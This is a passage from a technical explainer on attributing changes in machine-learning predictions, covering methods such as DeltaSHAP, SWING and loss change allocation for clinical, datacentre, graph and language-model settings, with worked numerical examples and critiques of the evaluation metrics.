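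These ratings measure whether the explanations made clinical sense, not whether they were true of the model. The alerts came from a separate model, so the explanations might not describe the calculation that triggered the alerts. Even an explanation that is true of the model may be a bad guide to treatment. Hardt and colleagues left medications out of the explanations partly for this reason. Doctors give norepinephrine to patients in shock, for example, so it is associated with a high risk of death even though it reduces that risk.

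### Updating the explanation at every reading

*DeltaSHAP* applies the Shapley value to the same problem and is fast enough to run every time new measurements arrive. It also gives each score a sign, which shows whether the measurement raised or lowered the risk. Two earlier methods for live monitoring, FIT and WinIT, estimate only how much a measurement mattered.

The method compares the current prediction with the prediction the model would make if the newest measurements were missing:

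$$\Delta = f(X_{T-W+1:T}) - f(X_{T-W+1:T} \setminus X_T) .$$

To treat a feature as missing, it fills in the feature's previous value, as the hospital's own software would. It then reveals the new measurements one at a time in 25 random orders and averages the resulting shifts. A final step rescales the scores so that they add up to $\Delta$. In principle this step should change nothing, because the shifts within any complete ordering already add up to $\Delta$.

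*DeltaSHAP* presents $\Delta$ as the difference between consecutive predictions, which is only approximately right. In the lactate example, the logit rose from 2 to 4. If the hour-4 reading were missing, the model would copy forward the value of 1 from hour 3 and compute $0 + 2 + 1 = 3$. The method would therefore explain only the rise from 3 to 4, which is due to the new reading, and omit the rise from 2 to 3, which comes from the window moving forward. This restriction is sensible if the doctor only wants to know what the latest tests revealed, but it is a problem if the risk changed mainly because of delayed or dropped readings.

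The experiments used MIMIC-III and a sepsis dataset, PhysioNet 2019, with about 40,000 intensive-care stays in each. The main test took the newest measurements, removed the quarter that a method ranked highest, and measured how far the prediction moved. On MIMIC-III, *DeltaSHAP* scored 22.59, 62% higher than the next-best method's 13.95. It also took a third less time than the fastest alternatives. On the sepsis data, its lead was only about 13%, and other methods did better on some measures of how much the removals reduced the model's accuracy.

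The test also favours the method because it removes a measurement by filling in the previous value, which is how the method defines a measurement's contribution. Several of the competing methods were built to explain the whole prediction from a different baseline. The results are therefore good evidence that the method works as designed, but weaker evidence that it gives doctors a better explanation of why a risk changed.

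### Adding a text one token at a time

An even simpler way to explain a changing prediction is to credit each new event with the change that follows it. Hardt and colleagues also tried this, giving the event at time $t$ a score of $p_t - p_{t-1}$. The scores add up exactly to the total change, and later events never alter them. But the predictions were noisy, so the team trained the model with an extra penalty on large jumps. Even with this penalty, the raters accepted only 40% of the chosen results.

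The same rule suits language models well. Most of them are decoder-only transformers, in which the calculation at each token can use that token and the ones before it, but none that come later. Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Inference*, used this property to explain text classifiers. They apply the classifier's final layer at every position, which gives a series of intermediate predictions $p_1, \dots, p_n$ in a single run. The score of token $i$ for class $c$ is

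$$\phi_i = p_i^c - p_{i-1}^c .$$

These scores depend on word order. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a logit of 0 before the text starts, where positive numbers mean a favourable review. In "Good it was not", the logit might rise to +2 after "good" and end at −2 after "not", so "good" scores +2 and "not" scores −4. In "It was not good", the logit might be −1 after "not" and −2 after "good", so "not" and "good" each score −1. The score for "good" is favourable in the first sentence and unfavourable in the second, even though the sentences have the same meaning and the same final logit.

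The actual order is the right one for explaining how the prediction developed as the text came in, because a Shapley average would include orders that never occurred. But the dependence on order is a nuisance when the goal is to find which words matter in the finished review. Kariyappa and colleagues have that goal, so they also offer a version that runs the model repeatedly with different words masked and combines all the intermediate predictions into approximate Shapley values.

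The comparison of the two versions covered seven classification tasks and models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each test started with a fully masked text and restored its words or sentences from the highest score to the lowest, tracking the probability of the correct class. A better explanation makes the probability rise earlier, which gives a higher average. On short film-review excerpts scored by word, the single-run version averaged 0.84 and the repeated-run version 0.946. On longer reviews scored by sentence, the averages were closer, at 0.951 and 0.97, perhaps because sentences depend less on one another than words do. The single-run version still beat every other method that used similar compute on five of the seven tasks, so it is a good choice when speed matters.

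However, its scores are approximate because the method treats the prediction halfway through a text as the prediction for the whole text with the second half masked. Kariyappa and colleagues note that the error from this approximation can vary with the position, the length of the text and the model.

### When the model changes too

Sometimes the input and the model both change. A person's credit score may rise over a year because they saved money, because the bank installed a new model, or for both reasons. Suppose the old model is $f_{\text{old}}(x) = 2x$, the new one is $f_{\text{new}}(x) = 3x$, and the input goes from 1 to 2. The output then rises from 2 to 6. We can divide this change of 4 between the input and the model by replacing one at a time.

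| | Input's share | Model's share |
|---|---|---|
| Change the input first, then the model | 4 − 2 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Change the model first, then the input | 6 − 3 = 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Average of the two orders | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The shares differ because of an interaction. The new input alone would have added 2 and the new model alone would have added 1, which leaves 1 that appears only when both change. Whichever change comes last gets this extra 1, and the average divides it equally. Budhathoki and colleagues use this average, which is the Shapley value for two causes:

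$$\pi_{\text{model}} = \tfrac12\big[f_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{old}}) - f_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{old}})\big] + \tfrac12\big[f_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{new}}) - f_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{new}})\big],$$

$$\pi_{\text{input}} = \tfrac12\big[f_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{new}}) - f_{\text{old}}(x_{\text{old}})\big] + \tfrac12\big[f_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{new}}) - f_{\text{new}}(x_{\text{old}})\big].$$

The calculation needs only four predictions, but two of them were never made in practice: the old model's prediction for the new input and the new model's prediction for the old input. A second version of the method treats every feature as a separate cause alongside the model. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of features, and beyond about 30 features it needs random sampling.

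An equal split is a convention, and Budhathoki and colleagues say that a natural order, where there is one, may be preferable. If a hospital installs a new model at noon and a patient's results arrive at 2 pm, it makes sense to change the model first, which gives shares of 3 and 1 in the example. Averaging can also hide large effects. Suppose the model changes from $x$ to $-x$ while the input changes from 1 to −1. The output starts and ends at 1, but in either order the first change lowers it by 2 and the second raises it by 2. Both causes therefore get an average of zero, even though either one alone would have reversed the output's sign. Reporting the two orders separately would reveal these effects.

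Budhathoki and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 595 American heads of household. They fitted one linear model of earnings for 1976 and another for 1982, then explained the rise in average earnings. About 76% of the rise came from the change in the model and 24% from changes in the inputs, mostly additional work experience. The method correctly attributed none of the rise to changes in education, which had stayed the same.

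The 76% attributed to the "model" includes anything that raised earnings without changing people's recorded characteristics, because the "model" here stands for how the labour market turned those characteristics into pay. That would include general inflation if the figures were not adjusted for it. Budhathoki and colleagues find the result plausible because the coefficient for white-collar work fell from 0.43 to 0.26, at a time when many new white-collar jobs were badly paid. But a lower coefficient reduces predicted earnings, so it cannot explain a rise in earnings.

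The scale also matters, because the models predict the logarithm of earnings. One person's apparent 34% growth in earnings is growth in the logarithm, from 6.2 to 8.3. In dollars, the person's earnings grew about eightfold.

Some of these difficulties disappear for a deployed machine-learning model. In the survey, the researchers had to estimate both mechanisms from data, and their simulations showed that the resulting shares can be quite unreliable when the true relationship is not linear. By contrast, a bank that has kept both versions of its credit model can calculate all four predictions exactly.

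### Explanations under data drift

Organisations do not always keep the old version of a model, and they may reuse old explanations after retraining. They may also keep a model unchanged while the data shift, which is called drift. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) examined both situations using card transactions. The model was an isolation forest, which flags a transaction as suspicious if a few random splits are enough to separate it from the rest. It was trained on the first 60% of the transactions, and the rest formed four consecutive periods. In each period, more than half of the features had a different distribution from the training data, but tests detected no change in the relationship between the features and fraud.

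To check an explanation, Ozechi replaced the five features it ranked highest with their typical values and measured how much the model's score changed. From the first period to the last, this effect fell by 9.1% for the unchanged model and by between 3.5% and 10.7% for models retrained on a single period. The model's ability to detect fraud fell much more, so in this case ordinary performance monitoring would also have revealed a problem.

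The explanations may not have gotten worse. Importance became more spread out over the same periods, with the top five features' share of the total falling from 18% to 17%, so replacing five features would have less effect even if the explanations were perfectly accurate.

The evidence on reused explanations is clearer. Features chosen by the original model's explanations had only 72% to 77% as much effect on retrained models as features chosen by fresh explanations. This gap did not widen over the four periods, and the features chosen by the original explanations still had about 14 to 16 times the effect of random features. These results come from one dataset, one type of model and one attribution method, so the percentages may not apply to a hospital or a language model. But the loss appeared in all four periods, which is a good reason to recalculate explanations after every update. It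 is also a reason to archive the old model along with its explanations, because the old model is needed to find out what it would have predicted for today's input.

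## Choosing the path between two inputs

In the pay example, only the hours changed. Suppose the hourly rate also rises from 2 to 4, so the input $(x_1, x_2)$ moves from (1, 2) to (3, 4) and the pay rises from 2 to 12. Integrating from the old input to the new one divides this change of 10 exactly between the hours and the rate, but their shares depend on the path.

| Path from (1, 2) to (3, 4) | Hours | Rate | Total |
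|---|---|---|---|
| Change the hours, then the rate | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Change the rate, then the hours | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Straight line | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Raise the rate to 10, change the hours, lower the rate to 4 | 20 | −10 | 10 |

The share of the change attributed to the hours is the two extra hours multiplied by the average rate that applies while the hours increase. That rate is 2 if the hours change first, 4 if the rate changes first, and 3 along the straight line. The remaining path passes through a rate of 10, which never applied, and attributes twice the actual change to the hours.

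For a path $\gamma(\alpha)$ that runs from the old input at $\alpha = 0$ to the new one at $\alpha = 1$, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha .$$

The integrand, summed over the features, is the rate at which the output changes along the path. Its integral is therefore the new output minus the old one on every path, so even a badly chosen path satisfies completeness. In *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that once the path is fixed, this integral is the only rule that satisfies a certain set of axioms. They treat the choice of path as a separate modelling decision, which explanations often hide.

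The straight line treats the features alike, and for this function it gives the same shares as averaging over the two orders. But if the person got the raise before taking on the extra hours, the shares of 8 and 2 describe what happened.

### Paths through inputs that never occur

A path can also pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the model's behaviour may be arbitrary. Suppose a hospital stores every temperature twice, as $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a model computes $f = x_1 + 5(x_1 - x_2)^2$. The squared term is zero for every real record, so removing it would not have improved the fit to the training data. When the temperature rises from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises by 1. The straight-line path attributes 1 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Changing $x_1$ first gives 6 and −5, because the path goes through (1, 0), where the two copies disagree. Both answers are complete,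 but the second mostly describes the squared term, which affects no real prediction.

Straight lines can have the same problem, especially if they start far from real data. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) warns that an all-zero baseline often introduces artefacts for this reason. Straight lines cause another problem in medical records, such as the intensive-care data that Kim and colleagues use, which represent a coma score as a set of indicators, one for each possible value. Halfway between two different scores, the line has two indicators at ½, which no patient's record would have.

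*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews several of the many other paths researchers have proposed. Blur integrated gradients starts with a blurred image and gradually sharpens it. Guided integrated gradients first changes the features the output is least sensitive to. Manifold integrated gradients stays within the images that a generative model can produce. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) compares path methods and finds that they all preserve completeness, though they may differ on other axioms.

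*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a path that follows the causal relationships among the features, which changes what the scores mean. A feature the model does not use can receive credit if it influences one the model does use. This could help someone looking for root causes, but the scores then mix facts about the world with facts about the model.

### SWING: a path through the patient's own record

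In monitoring, the patient's record contains a series of realistic inputs between the old one and the new one. Kim and colleagues use these inputs in SWING (Shifted Window Integrated Gradients), which modifies integrated gradients in three ways.

SWING replaces the zero baseline with the window that ended one step earlier. Consecutive windows usually look alike, so the path between them stays close to real data. But a change from $T_1$ to $T_2$ then needs two explanations with different baselines, the mismatch described in the previous section. If $f_T$ is the prediction at time $T$, the subtracted scores add up to

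$$(f_{T_2} - f_{T_2-1}) - (f_{T_1} - f_{T_1-1}),$$

which is the difference between two one-step changes, not the change from $T_1$ to $T_2$.

To restore completeness, SWING uses both baselines for both predictions and averages the results. Let $\mathrm{IG}(a \to b)$ be the scores from integrating from the window that ends at $a$ to the one that ends at $b$. Then

$$\varphi_{\text{SWING}} = \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{2} \big[\mathrm{IG}(T_i - 1 \to T_2) - \mathrm{IG}(T_i - 1 \to T_1)\big].$$

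Each baseline's prediction now appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and the total is $f_{T_2} - f_{T_1}$.

The remaining modification is for long gaps, where a straight line between two windows could again pass through unrealistic inputs. SWING instead moves through every window in between, one step at a time. The corners of this path are windows that actually occurred, but the points between them mix two neighbouring windows, so the half-and-half coma scores can still appear.

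In the lactate example from the previous section, the model weights its three readings by 0.5, 2 and 1, from oldest to newest. The readings in hours 1 to 4 are 2, 0, 1 and 2, so the logit rises from 2 to 4 between hours 3 and 4. SWING also uses the window that ends at hour 2, so we assume a reading of 2 at hour 0.

| Scores from integrating | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
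| From the hour-2 window to the hour-4 window | | −1 | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| From the hour-3 window to the hour-4 window | | −1 | +2 | +1 | +2 |
| From the hour-2 window to the hour-3 window | 0 | −4 | +1 | | −3 |
| From the hour-3 window to itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | | 0 |
| SWING: average of the top two rows minus average of the next two | 0 | +1 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +2 |

With a zero baseline, the scores for the four hours were −1, 0, +1 and +2. SWING gives the zero reading at hour 2 a score of +1. That low reading had the largest weight in the old prediction and kept the logit low, but it has much less weight in the new one. SWING's score is a reasonable account of this delayed effect.

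The scores can also depend on readings that neither prediction uses. If the reading at hour 0 had been 4, hours 1 and 2 would each have scored +0.5, although neither prediction uses hour 0. Hour 0 affects the scores only through the baselines, and it changes only how a feature's share is spread over time. The two paths from any one baseline differ by the stretch from the old window to the new one, so each feature's total over all hours is the same as if SWING had integrated directly along that stretch. Someone who only wants to know how much heart rate and lactate each contributed could skip the earlier baselines.

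### Testing SWING by removing readings

Kim and colleagues tested SWING mainly by removing readings and watching how the explained change $g$ responded. Two of their metrics come from Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, who noticed that removing many readings at once can hide their effects. If one reading raises the output by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both together changes nothing. Removing them one at a time produces two movements of 5. Cumulative prediction difference (CPD) adds up such movements:

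$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big| g(X_k) - g(X_{k+1}) \big| ,$$

where $X_k$ is the record without its $k$ highest-scoring readings. A good explanation should have a high CPD. Cumulative prediction preservation (CPP) uses the same formula but removes the lowest-scoring readings, so a good explanation should have a low CPP.

Some of the nine metrics also give credit for ordering the top readings correctly, or average a reading's scores over many predictions. Another is the correlation between the sizes of the scores and the measured effects. The researchers remove a reading by replacing it with the previous value, because zeros produce unrealistic records. On their measure of how unrealistic the altered records are, zeros scored 0.84, averages 0.22 and previous values 0.09.

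The main experiment compared SWING with 14 other methods on MIMIC-III, with a model that uses 48 hours of data to predict death within 24 hours. Each test removed 50 readings. The table gives CPD and CPP multiplied by 1,000, for changes over one hour and over 24 hours.

| Method | CPD, 1 hour | CPP, 1 hour | Correlation, 1 hour | CPD, 24 hours | CPP, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 | 0.40 | 41.07 | 60.29 |
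| SWING without averaging over baselines | | | | 55.01 | 71.01 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 | 0.21 | | |
| TIMING | 14.99 | 31.22 | 0.19 | 58.83 | 97.93 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 13.42 | 33.55 | 0.17 | 45.75 | 103.48 |

For changes in risk over one hour, SWING had the best result on seven of the nine metrics. Its CPD was 22% higher than that of WinIT, the runner-up, and its CPP was 39% lower. Most hourly changes are tiny, but SWING also led when the risk moved by at least 10 percentage points, with a CPD 16% above WinIT's. It also did well with two other model designs and on data about human movement.

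Other methods beat SWING on the two remaining metrics. WinIT scored 24.87, compared with 22.27 for SWING, on the version of CPD that averages scores over many predictions. On the corresponding version of CPP, where lower is better, two older methods scored 12.07 and 16.92, compared with 18.20 for SWING.

Over 24 hours, SWING was still by far the best at identifying readings that hardly matter, but TIMING and ordinary integrated gradients were better at finding the most influential ones. The version of SWING without averaging was also better at this, even though its scores add up to the difference between two one-hour changes instead of the 24-hour change. A method can therefore get a high CPD while dividing up the wrong quantity, because CPD tests whether the top-ranked readings affect the output, which is only weak evidence that their shares are right.

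None of the metrics tests whether the scores have the right sign. Kim and colleagues ranked the scores by absolute value, so reversing every sign in SWING's output would not change its results. Their evidence on direction is a few case studies, which look medically sensible. Falls in blood pressure and blood pH raised the predicted risk, and a rise in oxygen saturation lowered it.

The removal procedure also favours SWING, as it did *DeltaSHAP*. It replaces a reading with the previous value, which is exactly the value in SWING's one-step baseline. One of the artificial datasets could have provided a more independent test, because it contains a planted spike that changes the label two steps later. But the published comparison on this dataset uses the same removal metrics and does not report how often each method found the spike.

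### A follow-up in datacentres

Rajkumar, Amure and colleagues (2026), in *AdaptiveDeltaXAI*, applied SWING to computers in a datacentre, where a model turns temperature or power readings into an anomaly score every 10 seconds. To avoid computing a new explanation when little has changed, their controller keeps a running average of the score and of its typical deviation from that average. For temperature, it triggers a new explanation when the score deviates by more than 2.5 times the typical amount. If the average is 0.10 and the typical deviation is 0.02, a score of 0.16 triggers a new explanation but a score of 0.14 does not. The controller also triggers one when the inputs shift unusually or the last explanation is 60 steps old.

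On a simulated 48-hour stream, the controller computed new explanations for 8.1% of temperature steps and 4.6% of power steps. In a shorter timing test, the average time per step fell from 63 to 10 milliseconds. Even 63 milliseconds is short compared with a 10-second interval, so the speedup matters mainly to an operator with many machines to monitor.

The controller also timed its explanations well. On public data from three servers, it produced a new explanation during each of the 30 labelled incidents. A fixed schedule with the same number of explanations covered 25, and a random one covered 26. On a harder dataset, the controller covered 54 of 72 incidents, compared with 38 for the fixed schedule and 29 for the random one. Between updates, the display shows the most recent explanation, labelled as earlier context. An engineer who overlooks the label could think the explanation is about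 the latest change.

Rajkumar and colleagues also tested how well SWING identified the causes of a change. For 50 moments during simulated temperature faults, they replaced up to eight of the highest-scoring readings with zero in both the old and new windows. If those readings caused the change in the score, replacing them should shrink it. The average reduction was 0.026 for a Shapley approximation, 0.024 for integrated gradients with a zero baseline, 0.011 for LIME (which fits a simple model around the input) and 0.006 for integrated gradients between adjacent windows. SWING came last with −0.015, meaning the change grew slightly.

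This does not overturn the hospital results, because the test used one trained model and every method's own 95% confidence interval includes zero. The version of SWING tested also started from windows five steps back and used a straight line for three of its four paths. Replacing readings with zero favours the zero-baseline method, and replacing them with previous values favours SWING. Still, the two experiments together suggest that SWING's lead depends partly on how the test removes a reading.

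### When the input is a graph

A patient's record contains the windows between two predictions, but when a link appears in a social network, the input changes from one graph to another with no intermediate graphs. Liu and colleagues therefore use a smooth curve that connects the two predictions rather than the two graphs.

A graph neural network makes a prediction about a node by passing information between neighbours, and from each node to itself, once per layer. Suppose a two-layer network makes a prediction about node J, and a new link connects J to K, which already has a link to L. Information can now reach J's prediction by four new routes: L→K→J, K→K→J, K→J→J and J→K→J. Naming the new link identifies the cause of any change in the prediction, but listing the routes also shows what information the link carried.

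The method begins by giving each new or deleted route $p$ a contribution $C_{p,j}$ to the logit of each class $j$. It uses DeepLIFT, which compares the network's internal activations on the two graphs. The contributions satisfy

$$z_j(G_1) = z_j(G_0) + \sum_p C_{p,j},$$

where $G_0$ is the old graph and $G_1$ the new one. In the 2021 version of the work, Liu and colleagues checked this numerically on two citation networks, and the sums always matched to within 0.00001. The contributions then serve as coordinates. Scaling them up gradually from zero to their full values moves the predicted distribution along the curve.

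Equal steps in these coordinates do not produce equal changes in the prediction. The method measures the distance between two predicted distributions $P$ and $Q$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_j P_j \ln(P_j/Q_j)$. For a small change $\delta$ in the coordinates, this is approximately

$$\tfrac12\, \delta^{\top} I\, \delta ,$$

where the matrix $I$ is the Fisher information, which describes how sensitive the distribution is to each coordinate. For two classes and a single logit, it is just $p(1-p)$. A logit change of 0.2 therefore gives a divergence of about 0.005 when the probability is 50%, but only about 0.0004 when it is 98%. A route that adds 0.2 to the logit matters about 13 times as much in the first case.

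A well-connected node can have more than 1,000 altered routes, too many for a person to read. Picking the largest contributions may not work because they can cancel. Liu and colleagues give the example of a logit change of 2 that consists of −9, +10 and +1. The two largest positive contributions add up to 11, but the +1 alone comes within 1 of the right answer. The method therefore chooses the routes jointly. It gives each one a weight $x_p$ between 0 and 1, requires the weights to add up to a chosen number $n$, and minimises

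$$-\sum_j P_j(G_1) \sum_p x_p C_{p,j} \;+\; \ln \sum_j \exp\Big(z_j(G_0) + \sum_p x_p C_{p,j}\Big).$$

This is, up to a constant, the KL divergence between the new prediction and the one the weighted routes produce. The $n$ routes with the highest weights become the explanation. The problem is convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Liu and colleagues also say the solution is unique, but convexity does not guarantee this. For example, two routes with identical contributions are interchangeable. Keeping only the top $n$ weights is an approximation, since the optimal weights may be fractions spread over many routes.

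SWING's path determines how much credit each feature gets, whereas the curve in the graph method determines only which routes to show, because DeepLIFT has already assigned the credit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the intermediate distributions need not correspond to any real graph. For instance, the method can include L→K→J and leave out K→K→J, but both depend on the link between K and J, so no graph would have one without the other. The curve is best understood as a summary of the change, since the network never passed through the predictions along it.

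The 2021 experiments covered seven networks of citations, purchases and co-authors, to which the researchers added random links. The 2024 experiments are more realistic because most of them use links with real dates. They cover three sets of Yelp reviews, two of rumours on social media, two networks of trust among bitcoin traders and one of messages between students. A ninth dataset consists of molecules with bonds added or deleted at random. The largest graph has about 870,000 nodes and 3.3 million links.

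Liu and colleagues tested each explanation by removing the selected routes from the new graph's calculation and measuring how close the prediction came to the old one. They also added the routes to the old graph's calculation and compared the result with the new prediction. In the removal test, their method came closest on all the datasets, ahead of DeepLIFT, simple gradients and two methods for static graphs. Its lead was large on one of the Yelp datasets and for some changes to one of the rumour datasets, but small or absent in other node-classification tests. The method also beat a variant that just took the largest contributions, which is good evidence for choosing routes jointly. However, the tests use the same divergence that the method minimises, and most of the competing methods are not designed to minimise it.

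The selected routes explained the change least well when the old or new prediction put almost all the probability on one class. Liu and colleagues suggest that a few routes are rarely enough to reproduce such a confident prediction. This limitation matters because a user may most want a short explanation when a model suddenly becomes almost certain that an account is fraudulent.

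## Finding when predictions changed during training

Dividing up a change in a model's predictions requires two versions of the model to compare. If a finished language model gives a wrong answer, its developers may not know whether it learned that answer in the first thousand updates or the last thousand. To find out, they need a record of the training run, because they would have to train the model again to recover any parameters they didn't save.

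### Recording a run

A useful record consists of checkpoints and a fixed set of held-out examples, which the model never trains on. Researchers score the same examples at every checkpoint, so any change in the scores must come from the model. Keeping the score for every example is best because an average can be ambiguous. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* points out that a bump in the loss can come from a batch of gibberish or from the model developing a new ability.

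The post combines the losses on the fixed examples at each checkpoint into a vector. It applies principal component analysis to find the few directions in which these vectors vary most. For a small network learning addition modulo 113, the path of the vectors changed direction just when the network began to solve sums it had not trained on.

Models usually change fastest early in training, so early checkpoints should be closer together. Pythia, a family of public language models built for studying training, has 154 checkpoints per run, at step 0, every power of two up to step 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. OLMo and LLM360 are other public suites with intermediate checkpoints (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, *LensLapse*, 2026).

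Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, used a smoother schedule. Their gap between checkpoints grew from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end of a million-step run, or roughly

$$\text{gap}(t) = 100 + 0.025\,t .$$

This required 222 checkpoints, whereas saving every 100 steps throughout would have required 10,000.

One training run is not enough to tell which changes are typical. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine more Pythia models with different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, making ten runs per size with the originals. Two of the fifty runs, both at the largest size, had sudden spikes in loss and unusual final accuracy. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that these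 two models' predictions were also unusually different from those of the other seeds.

### Gaps between checkpoints

Widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look sudden, even with a continuous score. Suppose the probability of a correct answer stays at 10% until step 4,100, rises steadily to 90% at step 4,900, and then stays there. Checkpoints every 100 steps show eight equal rises of 10 percentage points. Checkpoints every 1,000 steps show only 10% at step 4,000 and 90% at step 5,000, the same values they would show if the whole change had happened in one update between those steps.

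Checkpoint spacing limits what we can conclude from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten seeds of each Pythia size on short tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The same ability appeared at very different times in different runs, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. When it did appear, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. These checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps apart, during which a Pythia model processes about 2 billion tokens. The change was fast compared with the whole run, but we can't tell whether it took ten updates or 900.

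Baherwani and colleagues saved computation by using a binary search to find when each ability appeared. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, then one in the middle of whichever half had to contain the change, and so on. This works only if a model never loses an ability after gaining it, which they checked for their tasks.

Some predictions change more than once during training. LensLapse, a tool from Okada and colleagues, lets a user move a slider through a model's checkpoints in a web browser and watch its predictions change. It applies the logit lens, which converts the numbers inside each layer into a prediction of the next token, as if that layer were the last. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", a Pythia model with 70 million parameters first ranked "Tokyo" top at step 8,000. It ranked other tokens higher for most of the period from step 12,000 to step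 56,000, and then "Tokyo" recovered. "Tokyo" was the top prediction at only 10 of the 38 checkpoints, and its final probability was 8%. A binary search could have placed its first appearance tens of thousands of steps too late.

LensLapse is most useful for finding changes in a model's predictions during training before writing code to study them properly. Okada and colleagues warn that the logit lens can be unreliable in the middle layers, so a token that appears there is weak evidence of what the model has learned.

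### Learning curves for a million tokens

Chang and colleagues conducted the most detailed early study of when individual predictions change. They trained five language models with 124 million parameters each, every one with a different seed and data order. At every checkpoint, they measured the models' surprisal on the same million held-out tokens, ten from each of 100,000 passages. Surprisal is $-\log_2 P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the actual token. A random guess among the models' 50,000 possible tokens has a surprisal of 15.6 bits.

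Chang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each token's surprisal and summarised it with five measures. Suppose a curve falls from 15.6 bits, which is chance, to 6, climbs to 9, and then settles at 4. The model "acquires" the token when the curve first falls to 9.8 bits, halfway between chance and the curve's lowest point. The token's forgettability is 3 bits, the sum of all the rises in the curve. They then used linear regression to see how well simple features of the text predicted each measure.

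| Measure | Calculation for each token | Variance explained by the token's frequency | Variance explained by all six text features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final surprisal | Average over the last quarter of training | 27% | 61% |
| Variability within a run | Standard deviation over the last quarter | 25% | 32% |
| Age of acquisition | Logarithm of the step at which the curve gets halfway to its minimum | 76% | 78% |
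| Forgettability | Sum of all the rises in the curve | 8% | 27% |
| Variability between runs | Average squared distance between the runs' curves | 20% | 28% |

The models learned common tokens earlier, and token frequency accounts for most of the variation in age of acquisition. Forgetting is harder to predict, and all six features together leave almost three quarters of its variation unexplained. The best predictor of forgetting was the token's probability given the four tokens before it, which explained another 15% of the variance after frequency. Models were less likely to forget tokens with a higher probability. They also learned tokens slightly later, and forgot them more, when the context was longer.

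The age of acquisition can also be misleading. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were very unlikely in their local context but seemed to be among the earliest learned. For 96% of them, surprisal never fell more than 5% below chance. Their curves reached a slight minimum early on, which the formula counted as learning. "Forgetting" doesn't always mean that a model has become worse, either. If the model learns that several words could plausibly come next, it may assign a lower probability to the word that actually follows.

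### How far different seeds agree

Chang and colleagues found that a token's learning curve was similar from run to run. A token's curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than to the curves for 99.93% of other tokens. Many curves had matching peaks and dips. Since each run saw the data in a different order, a particular batch can't explain a change that recurs at the same point. They argue that some abilities can develop only after others. This is plausible, but the runs also shared a learning rate schedule, which could have synchronised some of the changes.

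Later work found more disagreement between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the multiple-choice answers of Pythia models trained with different seeds. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. The models had similar accuracy but often got different questions right.

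*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence, for each token, between the predictions of models trained with different seeds. It found four phases. Until about step 16, all the models gave nearly equal probabilities to every token. Their predictions then became much more alike until step 256, as the models learned how common each token was. The predictions diverged until about step 2,000 as the models began to use context, even though every model's loss kept falling. After that, predictions slowly became more alike again across seeds for the larger models, but not for the smallest. On rare tokens, models with different seeds finished training less alike than they had started.

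In the same study, Fehlauer and colleagues repeated the analysis on MultiBERT, another family of language models, and saw only the divergence and the slow return. MultiBERT has no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000, so the analysis would have missed the two earlier phases.

These results are compatible with the correlation above 0.95 that Chang and colleagues found between the surprisals of different runs, because correlation mainly measures whether the same tokens are hard for both models. If every surprisal in one model were twice as high as in the other, the correlation would be perfect despite very different predictions. All three studies found high agreement early in training, when the models relied mostly on word frequencies. A single run is therefore a fairly good guide to the order in which models learn common patterns, but a poor guide to when a model will learn a rare word or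 a particular skill.

### Dividing each change in loss among the parameters

A learning curve shows when the loss on an example changed, but not which movements of the parameters changed it. Loss change allocation (LCA), from Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divides the change at every update among the parameters. The share of parameter $i$ at step $t$ is approximately

$$A_{t,i} = \frac{\partial L(\theta_t)}{\partial \theta_i}\,\big(\theta_{t+1,i} - \theta_{t,i}\big),$$

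which is the slope of the loss multiplied by the distance the parameter moved. A negative share means that the movement reduced the loss.

In the small sepsis model, the gradient was $(-0.5, -0.25, -0.5)$ and the update moved the parameters by $(0.2, 0.1, 0.2)$. Multiplying these for each parameter gives shares of −0.100, −0.025 and −0.100, which add up to −0.225. But the loss fell by only 0.200, from 0.693 to 0.493, because the slope became gentler during the step. Lan and colleagues reduce this error by averaging the gradients at the start, middle and end of the step, with weights of 1, 4 and 1. The shares then become −0.089, −0.022 and −0.089, which add up to the actual change of −0.200.

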